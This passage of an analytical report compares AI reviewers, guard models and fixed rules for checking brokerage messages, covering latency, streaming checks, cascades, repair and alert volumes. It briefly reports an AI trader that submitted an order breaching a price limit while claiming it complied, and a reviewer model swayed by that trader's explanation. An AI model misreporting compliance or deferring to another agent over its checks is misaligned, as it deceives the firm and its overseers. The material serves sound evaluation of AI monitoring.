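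Voting mainly removes errors peculiar to one reviewer. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) notes that using several judges and reversing the order of answers address differences among judges but not the biases they share. In its data, AI judges' ratings of a text's wordiness correlated with its raw length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. Adding more judges of the same kind would make the average steadier, but it would still differ from people's ratings.

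People's mistakes seem to be less alike than AI reviewers' mistakes. Kohli estimates that ten human labels were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the test. This estimate is rough, but it suggests that replacing one of several AI reviewers with a person may help more than replacing it with another model.

### Access to the system of record

None of these votes would correct the old fee. The reviewer needs to get the fee from the system of record instead of from the document store that gave the generator the old one. The table covers the same 1,000 faulty messages, on the assumption that each reviewer catches 85% of the faults that don't come from the old sheet.

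| Arrangement | Caught of 300 from the old sheet | Caught of the other 700 | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0 | 595 | 59.5% |
| Majority of three reviewers, independent errors | 0 | 657 | 65.7% |
| Two reviewers, either can flag, errors correlated at 0.42 | 0 | 647 | 64.7% |
| Two reviewers, either can flag, independent errors | 0 | 684 | 68.4% |
| One reviewer with the current record | 255 | 595 | 85.0% |

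Recall can't exceed 70% while all the reviewers rely on the old sheet, however many the firm adds. Giving them access to the current record raises recall more than any of the voting schemes, without the false alerts that a second reviewer with the power to flag would add.

The last row is calculated rather than measured in an experiment, and it is optimistic because it assumes that the reviewer uses the record as well as it uses other sources. The search might retrieve the fee for the wrong share class, or the database might be out of date. The record also can't prevent errors of interpretation. Kohli's models were given the relevant text and still misread it in the same cases, and the reviewer can't look up in a database whether a customer will take "can't really lose money" as a promise.

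The firm should also give the generator the current record, since preventing the wrong fee is better than catching it. But if both systems then read the same database, any mistake in it will affect both. Somebody has to check the database against the fund's official documents from time to time, and when a figure is corrected, the firm should search for every message that used the old one.

### Abstaining when unsure

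An AI reviewer can pass a message to a person when its score is close to the threshold, or when repeated runs or different reviewers disagree. This is a good way to handle noise, and it should help with the self-preference that Roytburg and colleagues attribute to uncertainty.

In Kohli's study, all nine models gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items and split on the other 681.

| | Items | Majority verdict right | Majority verdict wrong |
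|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 319 | 290 | 29 |
| Any disagreement | 681 | 430 | 251 |

Sending a person every item the AI reviewers disagreed on would have caught 251 of the 280 wrong verdicts, or about 90%, if the person was always right. But people would have had to read 68% of the items. A brokerage's ordinary messages are much less ambiguous than the test items, so a brokerage would probably refer a smaller share. Its staff should judge the referred messages before seeing the AI reviewers' votes, to limit the automation bias discussed earlier.

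The 29 unanimous mistakes are 9.1% of the unanimous verdicts. Equally accurate reviewers whose errors were independent would have been wrong in about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts, so agreement is much weaker evidence than it appears. Abstention can't catch these mistakes, because nothing marks them as doubtful. In the fee example, every reviewer that consults the old sheet would confirm 0.40% rather than abstain, and a person could find the mistake only by checking some of the messages the reviewers had passed.

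## Whether AI review is fast enough to stop a message

A reviewer that checks the current fee list can still flag a wrong fee too late to stop the message. Once the customer has read it, the firm can only correct the error.

### What "real time" means

A vendor could call a reviewer "real-time" in any of the settings below, so a buyer should ask what the firm can still do with the message once it has the verdict. The delays in the table are rough estimates, not measurements.

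| Setting | What the firm can still do | Tolerable delay |
|---|---|---|
| Email that hasn't left | Block it, repair it or hold it for a person | Minutes or hours, or several seconds if an adviser is waiting to send it |
| Chat reply that appears all at once | Replace it before the customer sees it | A second or two |
| Chat reply that appears as the model writes it | Hold back the next sentence or cut the reply off | About as long as the model takes to write a sentence, often under half a second |
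| Message the customer already has | Send a correction | Until the customer acts on the message |

If the fund email goes to more than 25 retail customers, a principal must approve it anyway, so another ten seconds of AI review makes no practical difference.

Slow review can still cause a queue. Reviewing 200,000 emails at ten seconds each takes about 556 hours of processing. A firm that can review 100 at once would finish in under six hours, which is fine for a newsletter but too slow for a warning about today's market.

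Speed also matters when the firm reviews messages only after sending them. Suppose a generator makes the same mistake in every email and the firm sends 100 a second. If the reviewer takes seven seconds, about 700 emails go out before the first alert. An overnight review would raise the alert only after all the emails had been sent.

### What takes the time

A grounding check starts by retrieving sources. The model then reads the message, the policy and the sources fairly quickly, because it can process the words of a finished text together. Writing is slower because the model produces one token at a time, each depending on the ones before. A verdict alone may take only a few tokens, but written reasoning can take hundreds.

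Liu and colleagues found that their 8-billion-parameter guard model took about 57 ms per input. GuardReasoner, an earlier model of the same size that writes out its reasoning before each verdict, took 792 ms and was slightly less accurate. GuardReasoner wrote about 285 tokens per input, compared with 15 for the faster model, which reasons in internal numerical states instead of words. A separate small model can write an explanation on request in another 245 ms, so a firm could act on the verdict at once and generate explanations only for the messages it stops.

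The 57 ms figure is hard to interpret because Liu and colleagues ran inputs in batches of eight and don't name the graphics processor (GPU). If they divided each batch's time by eight, a message would wait about 455 ms for its batch to finish.

*AdaGuard*, the Capital One paper, reports much longer times. Its guard has three modes. It can reason about every policy, no policies, or only the policies it classifies as difficult. All times below are for runs on four Nvidia A100 GPUs, and the F1 scores are averages over six tests.

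| Reviewer | Tokens written | Time per input | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital One's guard, no reasoning | 116 | 2.64 s | 89.3 |
| Capital One's guard, reasoning on difficult policies | 669 | 7.45 s | 90.3 |
| Capital One's guard, reasoning on every policy | 1,069 | 11.55 s | 89.7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 121 | 3.91 s | 90.3 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, low reasoning | 199 | 8.12 s | 90.5 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, high reasoning | 1,600 | 62.97 s | 82.0 |

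Reasoning improved the average score of Capital One's guard by a point at most, and OpenAI's guard did considerably worse when it reasoned for a minute. Reasoning helped more on hard policies, where it raised F1 by 7 to 9 points in versions of Capital One's guard that had not been through the final stage of training. A firm might therefore want a guard to reason when checking for implied promises but not when checking for account numbers.

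Times from different papers aren't comparable. Llama Guard 3 took 29 ms per input in one of these papers and 830 ms in the other. Differences in hardware, batching and policy length could all contribute, so a firm needs to time an AI reviewer on its own system.

Both papers' times are for policy classifiers, and neither guard looks anything up. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a chatbot says that "digoxen" (apparently digoxin, a heart drug that can kill in overdose) isn't fatal. Their guard passed the answer, with an explanation that it was factual.

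A grounding check would add retrieval time to these figures. Chen (2026), in *COGNIT-Guard*, a paper about screening users' prompts, reports that one search of a collection of stored texts took about 29 ms on an ordinary processor. At that rate, looking up ten claims one after another would take roughly 0.3 seconds. Searching a large document store or a busy database could take much longer.

Even the slower of these reviewers are usually fast enough for email. In chat, a reviewer that writes out long reasoning is too slow to check every reply. Fixed rules take only a few milliseconds, so they can run in any setting.

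### Checking a reply as it appears

Many chatbots show each word as the model produces it. If the model writes 40 tokens a second, holding back a 160-token reply until it is complete would make the customer wait four seconds to see any text. Review during generation avoids most of that wait, but the reviewer has to judge unfinished text.

Suppose a chatbot writes, "You can take your money out without a fee. The exception is the first year, when we charge 1%." A reviewer with the fee schedule would reasonably report a contradiction after the first sentence, even though the full reply is correct. Other replies are fine until their last sentence.

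When a guard checks a reply as it is being written, later text usually can't undo an alert. *NExT-Guard* (2026) gives the normal rule for testing these guards, under which a reply counts as unsafe if it is flagged at any point. Each check therefore adds another chance of a false alert, so long replies are more likely to be stopped by mistake. If a guard wrongly flags 0.5% of partial texts and checks each reply 16 times, it will interrupt about 7.7% of safe replies, assuming the mistakes are independent.

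*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard that judges every token as it arrives. To reduce stray alerts, it acts only when it flags two tokens in a row. On English replies, the 8-billion-parameter streaming version had an average F1 of 81.1, compared with 83.9 for the version that reads whole replies. On Chinese replies, the scores were 85.0 and 87.1. In about 86% of 813 replies, the streaming guard's first alert fell in the sentence that people had marked as the first problem.

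A loss of two or three points is modest, but it was measured on harmful content. Instructions for making a weapon are harmful from the start, whatever follows. Statements about fees and refunds depend much more on the exceptions that come after them, so the loss could well be larger for a brokerage.

Checking whole sentences instead of single tokens gives the AI reviewer more context. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this without much delay by holding each sentence in a hidden buffer. The reviewer checks the first sentence while the generator writes the second, and the customer sees the first only if it passes. The reviewer then reads the first two sentences together while the generator writes the third, and so on.

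They estimated the delay by replaying replies that averaged 160 tokens in 16 short pieces, with a guard that takes 36 ms per check.

| Arrangement | Delay added to the whole reply | Earliest point at which the guard can act |
|---|---|---|
| One check at the end | 36 ms | When the reply is complete |
| Generator pauses for each check | 576 ms | Before each piece appears |
| Guard checks while the generator continues | 36 ms | Before each piece appears |

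The last arrangement works as long as the guard finishes checking each piece before the generator completes the next. At 160 tokens a second, a piece of ten tokens takes 62.5 ms, enough time for a 36 ms check. At 320 tokens a second, the guard falls behind and the added delay rises to 102.5 ms. A reviewer that took seven seconds per check would add nearly two minutes to the reply.

The guard caught 90.5% of unsafe replies within their first two sentences, averaged over five test sets, and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones at some point in the reply. At that rate, a service that sends 10,000 safe replies a day would wrongly interrupt about 740 of them. Most compliance teams would probably find that too many, though a real service's replies may be easier to judge than those in the test sets.

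A reviewer that does well on complete messages may not do well on fragments. In one test by Yu and colleagues, a model trained only on complete conversations caught 61% of unsafe replies within two sentences. Adding partial conversations to its training raised that to 89%. In another test, GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model they hadn't trained for the task, wrongly flagged 25% of safe replies, compared with 8% for their guard.

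One way to handle unfinished text is to forecast the rest. The guard in *Predict, Don't React* (2026) estimates how harmful the likely continuations of a partial reply are. It missed fewer unsafe replies than a comparable guard without forecasting. In the fee example, such a guard might predict the exception and let the first sentence through. But if the reply never mentions the exception, the customer will already have read a false statement. It is safer to hold a doubtful sentence until the next one is ready. A firm could use the "uncertain" verdict from Yu and colleagues' guard to decide which sentences to hold.

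Cutting off a reply can also make it wrong. If the reply appears without a buffer and the software stops it after "You can take your money out without a fee", the customer never sees the exception that would have made it correct.

The reviewer can't know that a disclosure is missing until the reply ends, but the software can still add a standard risk warning at that point. Adding text at the end doesn't fix a promise that the customer has already read.

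A firm may do better to hold short answers about money until the whole reply has been reviewed. A 50-token answer takes about 0.6 seconds to generate at 80 tokens a second, and a 60 ms check adds little to that. The reviewer then sees every exception, and the customer barely notices the wait.

### A fast check before a slow one

A cascade sends every message through a fast check and passes only the doubtful ones to a slower reviewer. If the fast check takes *t*₁, the slow one takes *t*₂, and a share *p* of messages needs both, the average delay is

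*t*₁ + *p* × *t*₂.

If 90% of messages need only a 60 ms check and the other 10% also go to a reviewer that takes a further 7 seconds, the average delay is 60 + 0.1 × 7,000 = 760 ms. That average sounds acceptable for chat, even though one message in ten is delayed by just over 7 seconds. A buyer should therefore ask a vendor for the delay that 95% or 99% of messages stay within, as well as the average.

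Delays grow when each message has to pass several policies. If a firm has six policies and each has an independent 10% chance of needing the slow reviewer, about 47% of messages will need it for at least one policy. Even if the slow checks run at the same time, the average delay rises to about 3.3 seconds.

A cascade can also miss faults that the slow reviewer would have caught. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 messages are faulty, and the fast check passes 10,000 messages to the slow reviewer, including 900 of the faulty ones. If the slow reviewer catches 95% of the faulty messages it reads, it stops 855, compared with 950 if it had read everything. The cascade cuts the average delay from 7 seconds to 0.76 seconds, but it misses 145 faulty messages instead of 50.

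The firm can recover some of these by sending more messages to the slow reviewer, but this lengthens the average delay. If the fast check confidently misclassifies a phrase, messages containing it still won't reach the slow reviewer unless the firm sends so many messages there that the cascade saves little time.

Chen built a working cascade and timed it on 130 queries. The fast check settled 123 of them and passed the other seven to a larger model. The average delay was about 42 ms, and 95% of queries took no more than 76 ms. The larger model took about 22 ms when it ran alone on its specialised chip, while the fast check took about 39 ms on an ordinary processor. The cascade was therefore probably slower than sending everything to the larger model, although the two timings may not include the same overheads. But it left the specialised chip free for most queries, which could save money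 on a busy service.

In a cascade, a fast check passes the replies it finds doubtful to a slower reviewer. If that reviewer takes seven seconds but the chat service sends any reply still under review after two, every doubtful reply will go out before the slower review is finished. The firm should instead hold those replies or show the customer something else.

### Repairing a message or starting again

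After a reviewer stops a message, the software can ask for a new one or repair the draft. *RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) compared these approaches on answers from four models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to prompts from six fields, including finance and customer support. The researchers' own AI evaluator scored 4,276 answers from 0 to 10, based on eight qualities such as privacy, reliability and transparency. Each of the 426 answers that scored below 7 went through up to three rounds of replacement and up to three rounds of repair.

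| Treatment | Answers brought into compliance | Usefulness afterwards (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Block the answer and retry, with no feedback | 49.1% | 4.74 |
| Same model revises the answer, using the evaluator's feedback | 60.3% | 4.78 |
| Separate safety-tuned model rewrites the answer, using the feedback | 96.9% | 3.65 |

The strongest treatment reduced usefulness by 22.3% from the original answers' score of 4.70. For example, a rewritten fund email might replace its claims about the fund with general remarks about risk and a suggestion to consult an adviser. The email would comply with the rules, but the firm would have little reason to send it.

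With feedback, the original model improved from 49.1% to only 60.3%. Most of the remaining gain, to 96.9%, came with the separate safety-tuned model, and so did the loss of usefulness.

The 96.9% also depends on the evaluator, which selected the failing answers, supplied the feedback and then scored the repairs. No people checked its scores. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that it may be biased and say future work should compare it with expert judgment. Its quick and thorough versions agreed only moderately (correlation 0.46). It also rated 93% of answers as lacking in transparency, which suggests a very strict standard. The experiment shows that a model can rewrite text to pass an evaluator when given that evaluator's feedback, but the same text might not satisfy a regulator or a customer.

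Repair can also make a message worse. Of the 169 answers that the original model failed to fix, 21 were lower in quality afterward. A firm should keep the first draft so that a person who takes over can see what the software changed.

Fixing the fund email's three faults one by one would probably preserve more of its value than a full rewrite, but the experiment did not test such narrow repairs.

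Repair also takes time. The median number of rounds was two for both kinds of repair and three for retrying. If a model needs two seconds to write a reply and the reviewer takes 0.76 seconds on average, two rounds add about 5.5 seconds. That is no problem for an email, but it is a long wait in a chat. In a chat, the firm can instead immediately show a sentence that a person approved in advance, such as an offer to connect the customer with a member of staff.

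## How AI reviewers and rules compare, and what they catch together

Fixed rules can check a chat reply in a few milliseconds, so a slower AI reviewer needs to catch faults the rules would miss. A firm or researcher can test this by running both on the same material and comparing their verdicts with labels from a separate source. The comparisons below cover financial statements, trading records, company disclosures and personal data, which only partly resemble customer emails.

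### Both methods on the same data

*FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) gave fixed rules and language models the same financial statements, taken from the annual reports of 43 large American companies. A program created the faulty statements by changing one figure in each, so the labels didn't depend on anyone's judgment. The main comparison used 43 clean statements and 62 faulty ones.

The rules, which test relationships such as whether assets equal liabilities plus equity, caught 51.6% of the errors and flagged no clean statements (100% precision). Nine of 14 complete language-model runs flagged 95% to 100% of the clean statements. Panda attributes this partly to incomplete data. If a statement leaves out some line items, the rest may not add up to the total even though nothing is wrong.

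The best run, with Claude Sonnet 4, caught every error and raised no false alerts on the 43 clean statements. Because that sample is small, the actual false-alert rate could be as high as 6.7%, at 95% confidence. The share of errors caught fell to 79% when the figures were rounded, as they usually are in published statements. In this test, the choice of model mattered more than the choice between rules and AI.

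In *ReguSim*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a marked trading record was part of a pattern of market manipulation, such as spoofing, in which a trader places large orders and then cancels them. A program generated the 900 records and their labels, and half the records were manipulative. The false-alert rates below are calculated from the precision and recall.

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | False-alert rate |
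|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 79.7% | 72.2% | 18% |
| Claude Fable | 75.1% | 75.3% | 25% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.6% | 70.9% | 42% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 91.7% | 62% |
| Logistic regression | 90.4% | 90.4% | 10% |

The rules raised fewer false alerts than any of the three language models, and only Kimi K3 had much higher recall than the rules. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, beat them all after training on similar records. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the language models, because they received written descriptions of the patterns but not every condition the program used to set the labels. Trading records also contain little ordinary language, which is what language models handle best.

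*AWARE-FX* (2026), which is closer to a test of messages, compares ways of finding passages in which companies report hedging, or protecting themselves against changes in exchange rates. One researcher labelled 300 passages. Plain keywords had an F1 of 0.673, a more careful lexicon 0.795, and the same lexicon with rules for negation 0.815. FinBERT, a small language model for financial text, scored 0.786 at its best.

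The test used so few passages that the gap between FinBERT and the best lexicon could easily be due to chance. FinBERT is also much less capable than a current general-purpose model. The gap between the careful lexicon and the plain keywords is much larger, so a vendor can make its AI look impressive by comparing it with a lexicon that nobody has maintained.

In privacy screening, a model can find names that fixed patterns miss. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) compares four designs on 100 documents containing 900 pieces of personal data. Fixed patterns caught 800 of them, or 88.9%, while the three designs that included a model caught all 900. All 100 missed items were names of people given as references, such as "Greta Fontaine". The rules could match the name of each document's main subject and the usual form of a phone number, but they had no way to recognise an unfamiliar name.

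None of the four designs masked any of the 600 business terms that were supposed to stay, but the designs with a model needed a stop-list, itself a fixed rule, to avoid masking "pallet jack". The patterns also took a median of 0.20 ms per document, compared with 13 to 38 ms for the other designs.

AI reviewers can also overreact to individual words, as lexicons do. Chen (see the discussion of speed) tested models on 238 harmless legal and compliance questions that mentioned crimes or other sensitive subjects. Two people labelled each question, and a third settled disagreements. Before special training, one model wrongly flagged 35.7% of the questions, compared with 5.9% for a classifier based on word statistics. After training, it flagged one question (0.4%). A firm that replaces its lexicon with a model without this training may therefore still get false alarms over individual words.

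### Behavox's comparison

The surveillance vendor Behavox (2024) reported a much larger advantage for AI in a submission to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets. A client supplied 690 sentences that a firm would want to flag, covering six kinds of risk. The client's old lexicon had a recall of 15.45%, compared with 86.94% for Behavox's AI.

Besides missing paraphrases, a lexicon can fail to distinguish messages that use the same words in a different order. Behavox gives the examples "Fill me before the client", which asks for an improper advantage, and "Fill the client before me", which does not.

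The test shows much less than the two percentages suggest. All 690 sentences were supposed to raise an alert, so it couldn't measure false alerts, and software that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The sentences deliberately included typos, slang and variations in wording, which are hard for a lexicon to catch. Behavox doesn't name the client, describe the lexicon, give the AI's threshold or report recall for each risk. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of sentences out of 690, so they may be averages across the six risks.

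Behavox also says that its AI is more precise than lexicons, but gives no precision figures. It describes a four-week comparison of alert volumes on the client's live messages, but the text of its submission gives no results. In RegTech Analyst's *The truth about AI false positive reduction*, Rohit Jain, an engineer at the rival vendor Theta Lake, advises firms to ask how a vendor validated its model, what the test data contained and how common real misconduct is. Behavox's submission answers these questions only in part.

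### Which faults each method catches

The following table gives the share of faults caught. A blank means that none of the studies cited here measured that combination.

| Kind of fault | Rules | AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures in a financial statement that don't agree | 52%, with no false alerts | 100% in the best run, but most runs flagged nearly every clean statement | Panda |
| Personal data in a fixed format, such as a phone number | 100% | 100% | *Redacting Personal Data* |
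| Names that aren't on a list | 0% | 100% | *Redacting Personal Data* |
| Manipulation in trading records | 72%, with 18% false alerts | 71% to 92%, with 25% to 62% false alerts | Luo and colleagues |
| Wrong application of a policy | 98%, using logic and a model to translate | About 95% | An and colleagues |
| Wrong number in an answer about a company filing | | 93% | Chen, Zhu and Wang |
| Suspicious sentences from employees | 15%, vendor's claim | 87%, vendor's claim | Behavox |
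| Outdated figure | | | |
| Missing disclosure | | | |
| Implied promise | | | |

The percentages in different rows aren't comparable, because the tests differed in difficulty and in how many false alerts they allowed. In the policy test, for example, both methods also refused most of the sound answers.

The last three rows include the faults that make the fund email hardest to review. Based on the earlier examples, rules seem likely to do better on outdated figures and fixed disclosures, and AI on implied promises. But a brokerage would have to measure this itself by running both methods on the same planted errors.

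### How many alerts people have to read

The large institution described earlier scans 5.5 million messages a day, and its lexicon raises 7,000 alerts, or about 0.13% of messages. An AI reviewer with a 5% false-alert rate would raise about 275,000 false alerts a day. At two minutes per alert, reviewing them would take nearly 1,150 people, compared with 29 for the lexicon's alerts.

The AI reviewer could be unusable at that setting even if it interpreted every message better than the lexicon does. Most messages contain none of the lexicon's words, so the lexicon can't raise a false alert on them. The AI reviewer judges all 5.5 million messages a day and could raise a false alert on any of them.

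The firm could raise the AI reviewer's threshold until it also produced 7,000 alerts a day. The fairest comparison would then be to count the real violations in each set of 7,000. None of the studies above makes this comparison, although a firm could do it with a single day's messages.

Another solution is to let the AI reviewer sort the lexicon's alerts. Suppose the day's messages contain 875 violations, and the lexicon catches 40% of them, or 350, but also raises 6,650 false alerts. The AI reviewer has 85% recall and a 5% false-alert rate, both on all messages and on the lexicon's alerts.

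| Arrangement | Alerts people read | Violations found | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicon alone | 7,000 | 350 | 233 hours |
| AI alone | About 275,700 | 744 | 9,190 hours |
| AI sorts the lexicon's alerts | 630 | 298 | 21 hours |

Sorting removes 91% of the reading and loses only 52 of the violations that the lexicon found. But the AI reviewer never receives the 525 violations that the lexicon missed, so the combined recall is 34%, and even a perfect AI reviewer couldn't raise it above 40%.

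The 5% rate may also be optimistic here, because all of these messages contain something that looks suspicious. If the AI reviewer wrongly kept 35.7% of the false alerts, as Chen's untrained model did with harmless questions, people would have to read about 2,670 alerts. That would take 89 hours, still much less than 233.

A firm could catch some of the violations the lexicon misses by having the AI reviewer check the messages the lexicon didn't flag, using a much stricter threshold. Suppose at this threshold it catches 30% of the 525 missed violations and wrongly flags 0.05% of sound messages. People would then read about 3,500 messages, including those from the sorted alerts, and find about 455 violations. They would read half as many messages as with the lexicon alone and find 30% more violations, although whether a real AI reviewer can achieve those rates needs testing.

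### What the two catch together

If a firm stops every message that either method flags, the combined recall depends on how much their misses overlap. With recall *r*ᵣ for the rules and *r*ₐ for the AI reviewer, and independent misses, it is

1 − (1 − *r*ᵣ)(1 − *r*ₐ).

Rules with 40% recall and an AI reviewer with 85% recall would together catch 91%. False alerts combine in the same way, so rates of 2% and 5% would become 6.9%.

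Misses often aren't independent, because an obvious fault is easy for both methods to catch. If the AI reviewer already catches everything the rules do, the combined recall is only 85%. At the other extreme, the rules could catch exactly the faults that the AI reviewer misses, and the combined recall would be 100%. All these cases follow from

*r*ₐ + (1 − *r*ₐ)*q*,

where *q* is the share of the AI reviewer's misses that the rules catch. The rules' overall recall says little about what they would add. A firm can estimate *q* by running the rules on the errors that its AI reviewer missed in testing.

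Adding rules can also produce many false alerts for each extra fault caught. In the earlier example with 1,000 faulty messages among 100,000, the AI reviewer alone raises about six false alerts for each fault it catches. If the two systems' misses are independent, and so are their false alerts, the rules add 60 catches and 1,881 false alerts, or about 31 false alerts for each additional fault caught. If *q* is zero, the rules add false alerts but no catches.

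Rules can also add much more than independence would predict. In the earlier example of a shared error, the AI reviewer caught 595 of 1,000 faulty messages and missed all 300 that repeated a fee from an outdated sheet. Suppose a rule compares fees with the current database and catches 270 of those 300, but no other faults. The rule's own recall is 27%, but adding it raises the combined recall from 59.5% to 86.5%, compared with about 70% under the independence formula. This rule would help far more than another lexicon entry for "guaranteed", which the AI reviewer would probably catch anyway.

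Some evidence from privacy screening suggests that combining methods helps. *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection* (2025) describes a system that detects personally identifiable information (PII) by combining pattern matching with a language model. Across 13 locales, it did better than both a language model given no examples and a model trained to recognise names and similar items. The test used synthetic text and only one language model, so the size of the benefit could differ elsewhere.

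*Mind the Gap* (2026) recommends running patterns, a small word-labelling model and a large language model in parallel, so that the system misses only what all three miss. This is correct if one detection is enough to mask an item. Patterns can still miss items such as Social Security numbers, because a customer might well type the number with unexpected spaces or a missing digit. The paper overstates their reliability when it says they remove this risk entirely, however messy the text, since it also acknowledges that rules fail on non-standard formats.

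### Which to run first

Rules cost very little to run, but using them first to stop messages saves only 2.4% of the AI reviewer's calls in the example with 100,000 messages, because they flag 2,380. The saving is much larger if rules can also clear messages. If 60% of messages consist only of an approved template with values from the database, a rule can confirm this and let them skip AI review.

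A rule should clear a message only when the rule is enough to show that nothing in the message needs judgment. A lexicon check isn't enough, since it would miss "can't really lose money" in the fund email.

Running the rules first also lowers the AI reviewer's precision, because a smaller share of the messages it receives is faulty. If the rules remove 400 of the 1,000 faulty messages, the reviewer's precision falls from 14.7% to about 9.5%.

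Different methods can check for different kinds of fault. *An Agentic Workflow for Detecting Personally Identifiable Information in Crash Narratives* (2026) uses Presidio, an open-source detector, for phone numbers and email addresses, and a trained language model for names, home addresses and identification codes. A second AI check reviews the addresses and codes, which are the most ambiguous. This combination did better overall than using one method for everything.

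For the fund email, a sensible order would be for the rules to correct the return using the database and add the standard disclosure before the AI reviewer reads the email. The reviewer can then concentrate on whether the email promises too much. If the generator rewrites the email afterwards, the rules should run again on the final text.

The AI reviewer also shouldn't be able to override a rule on a question the rule can settle exactly. In one of Luo and colleagues' examples, an AI trader noticed that a share had risen 15.4%, well beyond the market's 10% daily limit. It still submitted an order at that price and claimed the order complied, but a fixed check rejected the order.

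In a related experiment, Claude Fable became more likely to accept such rejected orders when it could read the trader's explanation. Instructing it to explicitly check the order reduced this error. A brokerage could reasonably keep the AI reviewer from seeing the generator's explanation for an email.

### What firms do in 2026

*AI in Surveillance*, a guide from the surveillance software vendor Global Relay, says that most firms use lexicons and AI together to monitor employees' messages, but gives no figure. It also reports that about 70% of firms in a 2026 survey were piloting or deploying AI for surveillance, but that none "consider it ready to be fully embedded".

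The survey comes from 1LoD, which runs events and networks for banks' surveillance staff, and Global Relay was one of its sponsors. In *Surveillance at a crossroads*, an article for Global Relay, Clarke (2026) claims that "not a single survey respondent" had fully embedded AI in its operations. This differs slightly from the claim about readiness, because a firm could consider AI ready without having embedded it yet.

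Neither claim matches the results in 1LoD's *The 2026 Surveillance Benchmarking Survey & Report* (2026), at least in the edition made for another sponsor, MCO:

| Type of surveillance | AI in a pilot or active deployment | AI fully embedded |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic messages | 70% | 8% |
| Voice | 68% | 9% |
| Trades | 56% | 0% |

The statement that no firm has fully embedded AI is therefore true of trade surveillance but not of message surveillance. The 70% includes pilots, so it doesn't mean that 70% of firms rely on AI in daily work.

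1LoD doesn't say how many firms answered its survey. Most of the percentages would fit a sample of about 27, in which case 8% is two firms. The respondents monitor employees for market abuse, and only 7% have real-time monitoring, so the survey provides little evidence about checking AI-written messages before customers receive them.

False alerts are the most common problem in the survey, rated a medium or high challenge by 93% of respondents. One global bank estimated that a bank like it might get 650,000 alerts a year from electronic messages, or about 2,600 per working day. Yet 80% of firms have 20 or fewer people reviewing such alerts each day. 1LoD says AI and other automated tools now sort many of the alerts that lexicons and older language software produce. These firms therefore use AI largely to sort existing alerts, which saves the most reading but can't catch messages the lexicon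 missed.

Firms still use lexicons. More than half of respondents use over 1,000, according to 1LoD, but another passage in the same report puts 63% of firms between 501 and 1,000. The two figures can't both be right. One head of surveillance said people can't yet "get comfortable with one or the other" and probably use some of both. Part of the difficulty is validating language models, which 37% of respondents named among their biggest problems in managing the risks of surveillance models.
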